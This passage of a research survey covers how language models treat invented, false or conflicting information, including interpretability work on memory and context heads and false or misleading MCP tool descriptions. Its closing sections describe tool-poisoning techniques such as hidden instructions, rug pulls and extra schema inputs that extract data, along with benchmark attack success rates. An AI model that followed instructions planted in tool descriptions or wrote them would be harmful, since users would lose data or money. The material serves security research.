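Models also differ in how often they refuse questions about events after their cutoff, from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *LLMLagBench*. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash explained about a third of Jung and Gonen's invented terms. Questions about recent events may contain dates or other signs that the events are recent, while an invented term has none. A model that refuses questions about recent events may therefore be less likely to refuse questions about an unfamiliar product name.

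As with cutoff dates, a model's report of what it knows is weak evidence. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on dated facts with their claims to know about each period. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. Two Qwen models were near chance throughout but claimed knowledge until 2024. Guo and colleagues relied on this kind of self-report to group the false claims in their study, so some claims may be in the wrong group.

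### Invented facts inside the prompt

*PHANTOMBENCH* covers models that have a name but no description. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave models a one-sentence description. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer and replaced the real subjects with imaginary ones. For example, a model might read that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights and then be asked what they fought for.

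GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all scored nearly perfectly at finding answers in a text when no stored fact conflicted with it. On sentences that contradicted a known fact, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts, mostly because they declined to answer. A perfect score on this task shows that a model understood the sentence, but not that it believed it.

The models did much worse when the sentence was tentative. Their instructions were to answer "None" if the text didn't settle the question. But when the text said only that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights, and the models were asked what the Zogloxians fought for, they often answered "women's rights". They also tended to overlook an "if". Basmov and colleagues examined ChatGPT's errors on negated and hypothetical sentences and found that in about 95% of them, it had answered as if the qualification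 were absent. Telling the models to rely only on the text helped but did not solve the problem.

All four are old models, and current ones may well interpret such sentences correctly. The weakness would matter for technical descriptions, which contain many conditions. For example, tidewell's description might include the sentence "If the disk is nearly full, the originals may be deleted." A model that ignored the condition would interpret this to mean that tidewell always deletes the originals.

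Text about unknown things can also unsettle what a model does know. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models to judge true statements as true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions with 100 other statements placed before each one. Some came from familiar fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

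After the familiar fiction, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After the invented places, it stopped accepting 51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers built the names. For definitions of words, the figures were 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after invented words.

These figures do not show that the models believed in Norminsk. A model also counted as withdrawing a true statement if it chose "neither true nor false", which is a fairly natural answer after a hundred lines of made-up geography. Some of the effect may come from confusion about the question. Even so, unfamiliar material affected the models more than familiar fiction did, and an agent that reads a long list of unfamiliar tools might become less reliable about the ones it knows.

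Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for what makes one belief sturdier than another in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. But if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The paper defines the stability of a belief P as

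γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of statements x considered)

Here x ranges over the other statements in the test that the model does not disbelieve. Pr(P | x) is the probability the model gives to P assuming x is true, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief. A stability of 1 means that the belief holds under every such assumption. The researchers estimated these probabilities from each model's internal activity as it processed sentences of the form "Given x, P".

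Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that a model held with equal probability, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

None of those beliefs concerned a new technology, but the definition suggests that a belief about one could be easy to create and also easy to dislodge. A model that has just read about tidewell has one description and very few related facts to support it, and it would probably find several other descriptions equally plausible. This would be a weakness in version C, where the description is true but an old page calls the tool destructive, because the model could give up a true belief.

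None of these experiments gives a model a full description of an invented device, medicine or protocol and measures which parts it accepts. The studies of newly released Python functions perhaps come closest. Models usually used the documentation in those studies, but it was correct. A direct test could use several versions of one invented manual, some with errors that arithmetic would expose, like the Ostrel's ten seconds, and some with errors that nothing could expose, like the function of its button. If models accepted both kinds equally often, they would not be using their general knowledge at all.

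### False claims slipped into a conversation

People often include a false claim in a question about something else. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* They chatted with models about 1,000 popular films and then asked about the scene with the Hitler reference. They estimate that only 11.6% of the films contain one. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting, according to an article in Stuff by a member of the research group.

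GPT-5 said that 46% of the films had such a scene, and 68% when the user insisted. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 50% to 56%. Claude Opus 4 went from 8% to 9%, which is below the true share, so it presumably missed some real references.

In the main experiment, each model first wrote two false statements about every film. In a separate conversation, it judged whether they were true. Finally, a user named the false events as favourite scenes. DeepSeek's model agreed that they were in the film 64.6% of the time and Gemini 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 11.2% for Grok 4. Claude very rarely agreed. Most of the falsehoods a model accepted were ones it had correctly judged false when asked directly.

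The study uses well-known films, so it does not test unfamiliar subjects. But GPT-5 did much worse with the Hitler question than with its own falsehoods, possibly because the falsehoods contradict plots the model has learned. In one of them, the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* is recaptured soon after the escape, and GPT replied correctly that this never happens. A passing mention of Hitler contradicts nothing in most plots, much like the deletion in version B of tidewell. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their wording.

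The phrasing of a claim also matters in fact-checking. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, found that models fabricated significantly less when the researchers rephrased a claim as a question. Models in *PHANTOMBENCH* likewise fabricated less when the prompt left open whether a thing existed. A user who wants to know about tidewell is probably better off asking whether it keeps the original files than asking why it does.

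### Doubting what is new and true

Models also make the opposite mistake, denying real events that happened after their knowledge cutoff. Hours after the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* recounts the test and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as September 2024. With a cutoff that early, the model should have answered that it didn't know.

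ChatGPT's mistake would matter less if models corrected their answers when given evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and kept only claims that the models had judged false without evidence. They then gave the models genuine evidence from the sources that Wikipedia cites for each event.

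In another part of the study, the researchers gave the models older claims from fact-checking collections, with evidence the researchers had altered to be false. The last column of the table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that each model abandoned, calculated from its accuracy before and after seeing this evidence.

| Model | True new claims still judged false after genuine evidence | Correct verdicts abandoned after false evidence |
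|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 42.8% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 51% |

Llama3-8B accepted almost every true report about new events and was also the easiest to mislead with false evidence about old ones, as one would expect of a model that accepts whatever is in its prompt. The other models fit this pattern less well. Phi-4 rejected three quarters of the true reports, yet it also abandoned half of its correct verdicts when given false evidence.

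Some of the genuine evidence may have been weak, since a news article does not always state the exact claim. That would raise the figures in the middle column for every model, but it could not explain the large differences between models. A more important limitation is that the study used only claims the models had already rejected, so it does not show how often models reject true news. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) gives a partial answer for small models. Every model it tested judged news from after its cutoff less accurately than older news.

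Warning a model about deception can make it doubt true claims more. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash their briefing on persuasion strategies without the reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. On claims for which the model reported no factual basis, its average rating of true ones fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false ones did not fall, so it became less accurate. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower. GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem, so a warning that works for one model may need testing again on another.

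A model can also avoid both mistakes by repeating a new claim and naming its source. Models seem inclined to do this with recent events. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), even models trained to treat facts in the prompt as their own knowledge still tended to credit the prompt for facts dated after their cutoff. "According to its description, tidewell compresses old log files" is true in both version A and version B, but an agent cleaning up a disk must still decide whether to run tidewell.

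## What happens inside the network

An agent that runs tidewell has acted on the description, but that does not show that the model treats the description as true. Researchers have also examined the values a network computes while producing an answer. Most of this work uses small models and well-known facts, and it began with the narrower problem of how a network produces one answer when the prompt contradicts what it learned in training.

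### Copying and recalling

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a series of layers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network uses the vector of the final token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

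Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. It calculates how relevant each earlier token is, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block processes each token separately and works somewhat like a memory, because it can add facts associated with that token.

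In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how these parts interact when a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. They switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add related information to the vector for "France". Attention heads then carry information about the question to the final token, first that it is about a capital and then that it is about France. In the later layers, some heads copy "Rome" from the prompt, while others extract "Paris" from the enriched vector for "France". This raises the scores of both cities, and the model answers with the one whose score rises more.

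Attention heads can recall facts too, alongside feed-forward blocks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small whose weights link countries to capitals. The head still produced some capital cities when given only a country's initial vector, before any layer had added to it.

What a model has learned can also affect which text it copies. When Jin and colleagues supplied GPT-2 XL with both a true and a false statement about a capital, it gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, copying it from the true statement instead of recalling it. For a question about tidewell, the network has no stored answer to extract and little learned information that would favor one description over another, so a copied answer should face less competition. That would fit the high rates at which models follow descriptions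 of obscure subjects, but these experiments did not trace how a model processes text about something it had never encountered.

### Memory heads and context heads

The idea that particular heads favor one source comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as one that calls London the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital. For each head in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output added to the scores for "Warsaw" and for "London". Memory heads consistently favor the learned answer, and context heads favor the answer in the prompt.

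The researchers then multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7. The share of answers that matched the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that matched the model's memory fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head instead raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%.

This head evidently helped to recall geography and did not control how far the model relied on memory in general. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a broader collection of facts, such as which company developed a product. On those facts, the adjustment made both memorized and prompted answers less common and invalid answers more common.

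Jin and colleagues got more general results by removing several heads at once. Across eight models, this raised the average share of answers that gave the memorized capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing other heads raised the share that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads identified using questions about capitals also affected answers about languages and continents, though often less. A written instruction was less reliable. GPT-2 XL gave the memorized capital in 59.2% of cases without the instruction, but in only 12.5% when told to answer from memory. The researchers warn that the removed heads may have had other functions, but they did not test what else the models lost.

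### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether such heads keep their roles when the false text changes. They gave Gemma-2b, a small open model, either a single sentence with a false capital or a coherent passage that elaborated the same false claim. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after the single sentence. After the passage, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these two raised it by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. Li and colleagues call all four context heads, although a head whose removal makes the prompt's answer more likely would be a memory head by the earlier definition.

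Edits to several heads can also work against each other. After a false passage, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head to remove raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

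Li and colleagues also explain mathematically how one head can come to do both jobs. They consider a tiny transformer that has to learn two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying a token that appeared earlier in the text. One head in its second layer can do both, and ordinary training can produce such a head, at least in a simplified version of the network. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the head outputs the recalled fact if

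exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the copied token otherwise. C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it writes out the copied token and the recalled fact. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, the answer depends only on whether C₁ or C₂ is larger, and a small change in attention can reverse it. Real networks have many heads and layers, but this is a plausible reason why a slightly different text can change a head's role.

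Editing can still work if it takes this into account. Li and colleagues' method runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs to strengthen or weaken them. When the passages were false, this raised Gemma-2b's average rate of correct answers across six subjects from 0.2% to 73.4%. The rate was 10.5% when the model was instructed to answer from memory. Other settings of the method made the model follow the text more often.

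Anyone using such a method must still choose whether to favor memory or the prompt. An edit that favors memory protects a model against a false claim about a capital city, but it also makes the model more likely to ignore a correct notice that a function has changed. It wouldn't help with tidewell, because the model has no memorized answer to strengthen. An edit that favors the prompt would make the model accept versions A and B equally, because both contain the same description.

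An adjustment made with one set of prompts also probably wouldn't hold for others, because how much a model relies on its prompt doesn't seem to be fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiments of Yu and colleagues on 31 models. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about a hundred words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that rate. Further training after the initial phase made some model families rely more on memory and others less.

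### Following a claim and believing it

A model's answer can follow a prompt without showing that the model treats the prompt as true, just as a person can answer questions about a novel without believing its events happened. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term belief depth for how closely a newly supplied claim behaves like knowledge from training. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements.

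One of the false claims is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. The researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim (a system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation) and used whichever worked best on Llama 3.3 70B. Except with the most absurd claims, the model generally used what it had been told, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. A second group of models learned the claims through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on tens of thousands of artificial documents written as if a claim were true.

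The researchers challenged each model by telling it that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model gave up many of its claims, while the trained models mostly kept theirs. Four rounds of debate with another model had a similar effect, though it is sensible to give up a false claim when faced with good arguments.

Slocum and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations (the values in its vectors), on ordinary true and false statements. This probe classified most of the prompted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes on the new claims as well, to find any consistent difference from real knowledge, but these probes identified most of the false claims. That difference isn't necessarily disbelief, because the network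 may only be representing the claims as hypothetical or unusual.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger aimed to produce a model that would treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. Such a model would be useful for safety tests, such as seeing how it acts when it believes it is not being tested. Synthetic document finetuning can produce such beliefs, but each new fact requires another round of training.

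Their method trains one model on many facts. Each training example starts with a false fact inside a special tag in the system prompt, followed by a document, such as a news article or textbook passage, written as if the fact were true. The model is trained only to produce the document, so it learns to write text that takes the tagged fact for granted. The researchers had Claude write about ten thousand false facts on 31 subjects. Some were absurd (light is slower than sound), others were subtle technical errors, and the rest were about events before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers also mixed in true facts and ordinary requests so that the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged facts as always false or bring them into unrelated answers.

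The tests used facts that had not appeared in training. A judge model checked whether an answer acted on the fact and whether it named the prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the written reasoning before it. The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt. If a model is told that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and is asked how old the company is, "28, according to the facts provided" does not count toward the belief rate. A trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the founding date, assumed that the year was 2023, and answered 28. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

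On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. This rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model scored low because it usually did not act on the false fact, and when it did, it usually named the prompt as its source. In a smaller experiment with 80 facts, it acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers, and did so without naming the prompt in only 8%. The score of 0.09 therefore understates how often the model followed the prompt.

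The 0.86 rate is for facts from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was lower but also rose with training, from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. When the researchers replaced the one-sentence fact with a news article or policy document, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.77 to about 0.4, because the model named its source more often. The larger Qwen3.6-27B learned to go along with the tag, acting on the facts about 90% of the time after training, but it mostly still cited the tag, and its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2.

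On every test of whether the model applied a fact, it still tended to name the prompt as the source of facts dated after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger suggest this is because the model has no prior knowledge of these events. But a tool description usually contains no date, so a model may be less likely to keep track of where it learned about tidewell.

The training also had the side effect of making the model more likely to treat invented things as real. When the researchers asked whether invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional, the original Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real, and the trained model gave 0.116. A model trained to believe its prompt may therefore also accept made-up things that nothing in the prompt supports.

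### Reading falsity from the activations

A model could also get a high belief rate simply by not mentioning its source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore examined the activations with the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a network is ready to use but may never write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in a token's vector would affect the network's output at that point and later, averaged over many texts. The result is a matrix J, which converts a vector h from that layer into scores for words:

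lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to score the next token, norm is a standard rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector generally makes the model more likely to say the words at the top of the list.

One lens reading in that paper showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to steer a model. However, the lens can detect only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

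Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words at each layer were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar, in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model processed the tagged fact and before it received a question.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
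| Trained on a single false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on a single false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The original model distinguished true facts from false ones as soon as it had read them. After training on tagged facts, this distinction almost disappeared. Training could have changed how the network represents falsity, so that a lens built for the original model no longer detected it. To check this, the researchers built a new lens for each trained model and got similar results.

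Training a model to accept statements inside the tag apparently also made it less sensitive to false statements elsewhere in the prompt. False statements in the system prompt but outside the tag produced an average of 1.74 falsity words in the original model, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt anywhere, including in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate further, but the researchers caution that they were now training against their own measure. The model may have learned not to mention its source without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run, for example, the model almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

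The lens was not part of the reward, so it provides a partly independent check, but it does not always predict behavior. Among the facts given to the model with reinforcement learning, those with more falsity words were less likely to survive two rounds of objections, but there was no such relationship in the model without reinforcement learning.

### An ordinary model and a new tool

These results make it plausible that an ordinary model sometimes acts on a description that it internally marks as false. The original Qwen3-8B produced falsity words when it read false facts and went along with some false facts, but the published averages do not show whether these were the same facts. It may have gone along mainly with plausible ones that it had not flagged.

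It is also unclear whether the lens would pick up anything for tidewell. Most of the false facts contradicted something the model could have learned, and that knowledge presumably brought up words like "wrong". The description in version B contradicts nothing the model has learned, so there may be no internal warning to detect. Naming the description as the source is not necessarily a sign of doubt, because a model could track where a claim came from without assessing whether it is true.

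A network can evidently register a conflict without resolving it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied texts that contradict or diverge from each other, as in version C. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the passages in its prompt conflicted. For most kinds of conflict, the probes reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning they would correctly rank a conflicting example against a consistent one more than 85% of the time. This does not prove that the model detects the conflict in any fuller sense, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, or a difference in wording between the two sets of examples.

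Judging by its answers, the model seems to have made little use of this information. Llama-3.1-8B identified the right answer despite planted misinformation in 27.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 61.5%. Models also relied too much on whatever came first. When Llama summarized sets of about three documents on average, about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on its output. An agent might therefore give more weight to an old page calling tidewell destructive if the page comes before the tool description than if it comes after.

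Yang and colleagues reduced this effect by changing the activations. They calculated the average activation for each passage on its own and shifted the combined activation towards that neutral point. On questions where the passages came from different times, Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The model had apparently taken in more of the evidence than it used in its answers. The correction requires access to activations, which companies do not normally provide for their commercial models.

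## How tool descriptions come to be false

A model's trust in tool descriptions would do little harm if nearly all of them were accurate, but researchers who compared descriptions with code on public MCP servers found a mismatch in about one tool in ten. Most of these mismatches look like carelessness. Other descriptions are deliberate attempts to steer the agent. In tests, these attempts work anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the test design.

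### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues define a tool as a pair T = (D, C), where D is its tool description and C is its code. Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for the effects it has on its surroundings. The subscript "claim" marks what the description states or implies, and "act" marks what the code does. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

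Either the tool's claimed function differs from its actual one, or the code has an effect that the description omits.

The definition covers any difference in function, whether the description claims too much or too little, but it covers effects only when the description omits them. A description that warns of a side effect that never happens can therefore pass. That makes sense for a definition aimed at security, but a false warning can stop an agent from using a harmless tool.

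Shi and colleagues distinguish seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a tool that searches for files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
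| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared state change | Search local files by name | First opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Undeclared data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

The unmentioned deletion in version B of tidewell is an undeclared state change. One could also call it an undeclared function, since the subtypes overlap. Shi and colleagues give both labels to a real tool that saves a file and changes its permissions.

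People can also disagree about what a description implies. A developer used to gzip might argue that "compresses" implies replacing the original, in which case version B would not be inconsistent. Version C falls outside the definition because its description and code agree and the false text is in another document.

### A detector and its accuracy

Comparing thousands of descriptions with code by hand would take too long, so Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a detector that uses a language model to make the comparison without running the code. A program first searches a server's source files for the places where the server registers its tools, and copies each description. It then gathers the code behind each tool, including the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations, such as web requests.

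Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code. When the researchers asked only whether the two were consistent, the model found 47% of the mismatches in a set of real tools. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but 21% of the tools it flagged were fine. DCIChecker therefore uses both questions separately. If the answers differ, even just on the subtype, another prompt has the model weigh the two explanations and decide. The extra prompt was needed for 38% of the tools in the set.

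The detector had flagged 200 of the 400 tools in the set. Researchers labeled all 400 by hand and found that 192 of the flagged tools were inconsistent, a precision of 96%, and that five of the unflagged ones were too. The detector had therefore caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, a recall of 97.5%.

That recall is too optimistic for the full collection, where the detector flagged only about one tool in nine. If 2.5% of the unflagged tools are inconsistent, as in the test set, the detector caught about 1,830 mismatches and missed about 380, so its recall was roughly 83%. The 2.5% rate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses, but it suggests that the published count is somewhat low.

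Shi and colleagues also tested the detector on 280 mismatches they created by altering accurate tools. It caught 39 of 40 undeclared state changes, so it would probably catch version B of tidewell if it had the source code. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, catching 26 of 40, presumably because readers can disagree about when a description is too vague.

### How common mismatches are

The full collection contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, all written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the tools, or 9.93%. However, 2,170 tools had no usable description to check. Among the 17,030 that did, the share flagged was 11.2%. Some descriptions may be missing because the standard Python software for building servers can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a developer who writes no comment may publish a tool without a description.

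Mismatches were concentrated in certain servers. About 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases. Mismatched functions made up 75% of cases and undeclared effects the other 25%. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35%. Undeclared effects like tidewell's deletion were the main problem in only about 2.5% of all tools, which is still a lot for an agent that uses many tools.

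In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare the code of 10,240 servers with each project's documentation, such as its README file, and found a substantial mismatch in 13.6% of them. This figure looks similar to Shi and colleagues' but measures something else. The model may never see the documentation, and the program did not count claims that the code fails to fulfill, the most common problem in Shi and colleagues' data.

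In one example, the documentation of a server for a stock-trading service omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. An agent would presumably still find these functions in the tool list, so the omission mainly misleads anyone deciding whether to install the server. Severe mismatches were rare among the most popular servers, though some widely used ones still did things their documentation left out.

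### Careless and hostile causes

Neither study could measure intent, but carelessness probably explains most mismatches. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature that never gets finished. One tool in Shi and colleagues' collection is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, a mismatch with no obvious benefit to an attacker. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype of mismatch, and the researchers suggest that developers repeat habits and templates across tools.

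In other cases, it is harder to judge whether a hurried developer or an attacker wrote the tool. One tool's description says it asks for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but the code submits the order without asking. Another is described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but its code uploads them to an outside service. A third should only repeat a message back, but it also adds a secret key to its reply. The agent cannot tell from the description whether the mismatch is deliberate, and the user loses the same money or data either way.

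### Poor descriptions are not necessarily false

Far more tool descriptions are poor than false. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 856 tools from 103 servers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* They drew up six criteria from Anthropic's guidance and other sources: a clear purpose, advice on when to use the tool, its limitations, an explanation of its inputs, sufficient length and useful examples. Three small language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on every criterion. An average below 3 counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of weakness that is not necessarily an error.

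By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90% did not adequately state the tool's limitations, 84% did not explain its inputs well, and 56% did not make its purpose clear. Even without the requirement to include examples, only 3.0% of descriptions met the standard. Descriptions from official servers, such as those of GitHub and PayPal, did not score significantly better than those from volunteers.

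These scores do not show that any description is false, because the judges read only the text, not the code. They marked descriptions down for being incomplete or vague. PayPal's "Creates PayPal Invoice Link" scored poorly, though nothing suggests that it is untrue. The one-line description of tidewell would presumably score equally poorly in version A, where it is accurate, and version B, where it is misleading. A detailed description with limitations and examples could score well even if it were entirely invented.

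Poor descriptions make some falsehoods harder to notice. If nearly every description leaves out limitations and side effects, an agent can't treat a missing warning about deletion as evidence that the tool deletes nothing.

Longer descriptions also have drawbacks. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite descriptions to add missing information, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models. But the agents also took a median of 67% more steps, and they did worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task type.

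Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, count inaccuracy separately from other defects. Of 10,831 servers, 3,449 (32%) gave a wrong meaning for some tool's input, and 3,093 failed to describe what a tool returns. The 32% is close to the 35% of servers on which Shi and colleagues found a mismatch. The definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidental, but both results suggest that an agent connected to several servers will probably have at least one wrong description in its context.

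Wang and colleagues also had models choose among servers that did the same job. The models picked the server whose description met the study's standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Developers therefore have a good reason to write clearly. This includes dishonest developers, because a model that cannot see the code would presumably respond to the same wording if it were false.

### Ways to mislead an agent on purpose

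The simplest deliberate deception is a false claim about what a tool does. An attacker could publish version B of tidewell knowing that it deletes the originals. Nothing in the description would look suspicious. The agent would do what the user asked, and the tool itself would cause the harm.

An attacker can also hide an instruction in the description. The text might describe the tool correctly and then direct the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as sending a private file to an outside address. This can work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model usually reads all the available descriptions before it chooses a tool. The description may still match the code, so a check for mismatches between the two could miss the attack, but a careful reader can find the instruction in the text.

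A subtler method is for attackers to praise their own tool so that the agent chooses it over an honest one. The description might claim that the tool is the best of its kind, which is hard to call false because nobody can check it.

Finally, a user may inspect a harmless description and approve the server, which then sends a different description the next time the client requests the list of tools. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

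Tool poisoning is the planting of text in a tool description to steer the agent that reads it. It became widely known in April 2025. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), Invariant Labs showed that month that instructions in a description could make the popular applications Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. Several groups have since built benchmarks to measure how often such attacks work, mostly with hidden instructions.

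### How often hidden instructions work

*MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark, used tools from 45 real servers and found that poisoned descriptions succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across models and settings. It counts an attack as successful when the model produces the call the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this shows the model complied, but not that the call ran or did any damage.

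In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents run real tools, then inspected the agents' workspace for effects such as a changed file. They tested ten models with 12 types of attack, some of which used a tool's output rather than its description. The average success rate was 40%. For instructions hidden in descriptions, the average was only 20%, but the rate varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B never followed such instructions, while GPT-5 followed them 49% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 67%.

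The most effective attack in this benchmark was to add an input to the tool's schema for information the job did not require, such as the name of the model. The attack involved no instruction or obvious lie. Agents supplied the information 76.5% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 99% of cases. Agents may have given out the model's name so readily because it is hardly a secret, but the result shows that resistance to one kind of attack does not necessarily carry over to another.

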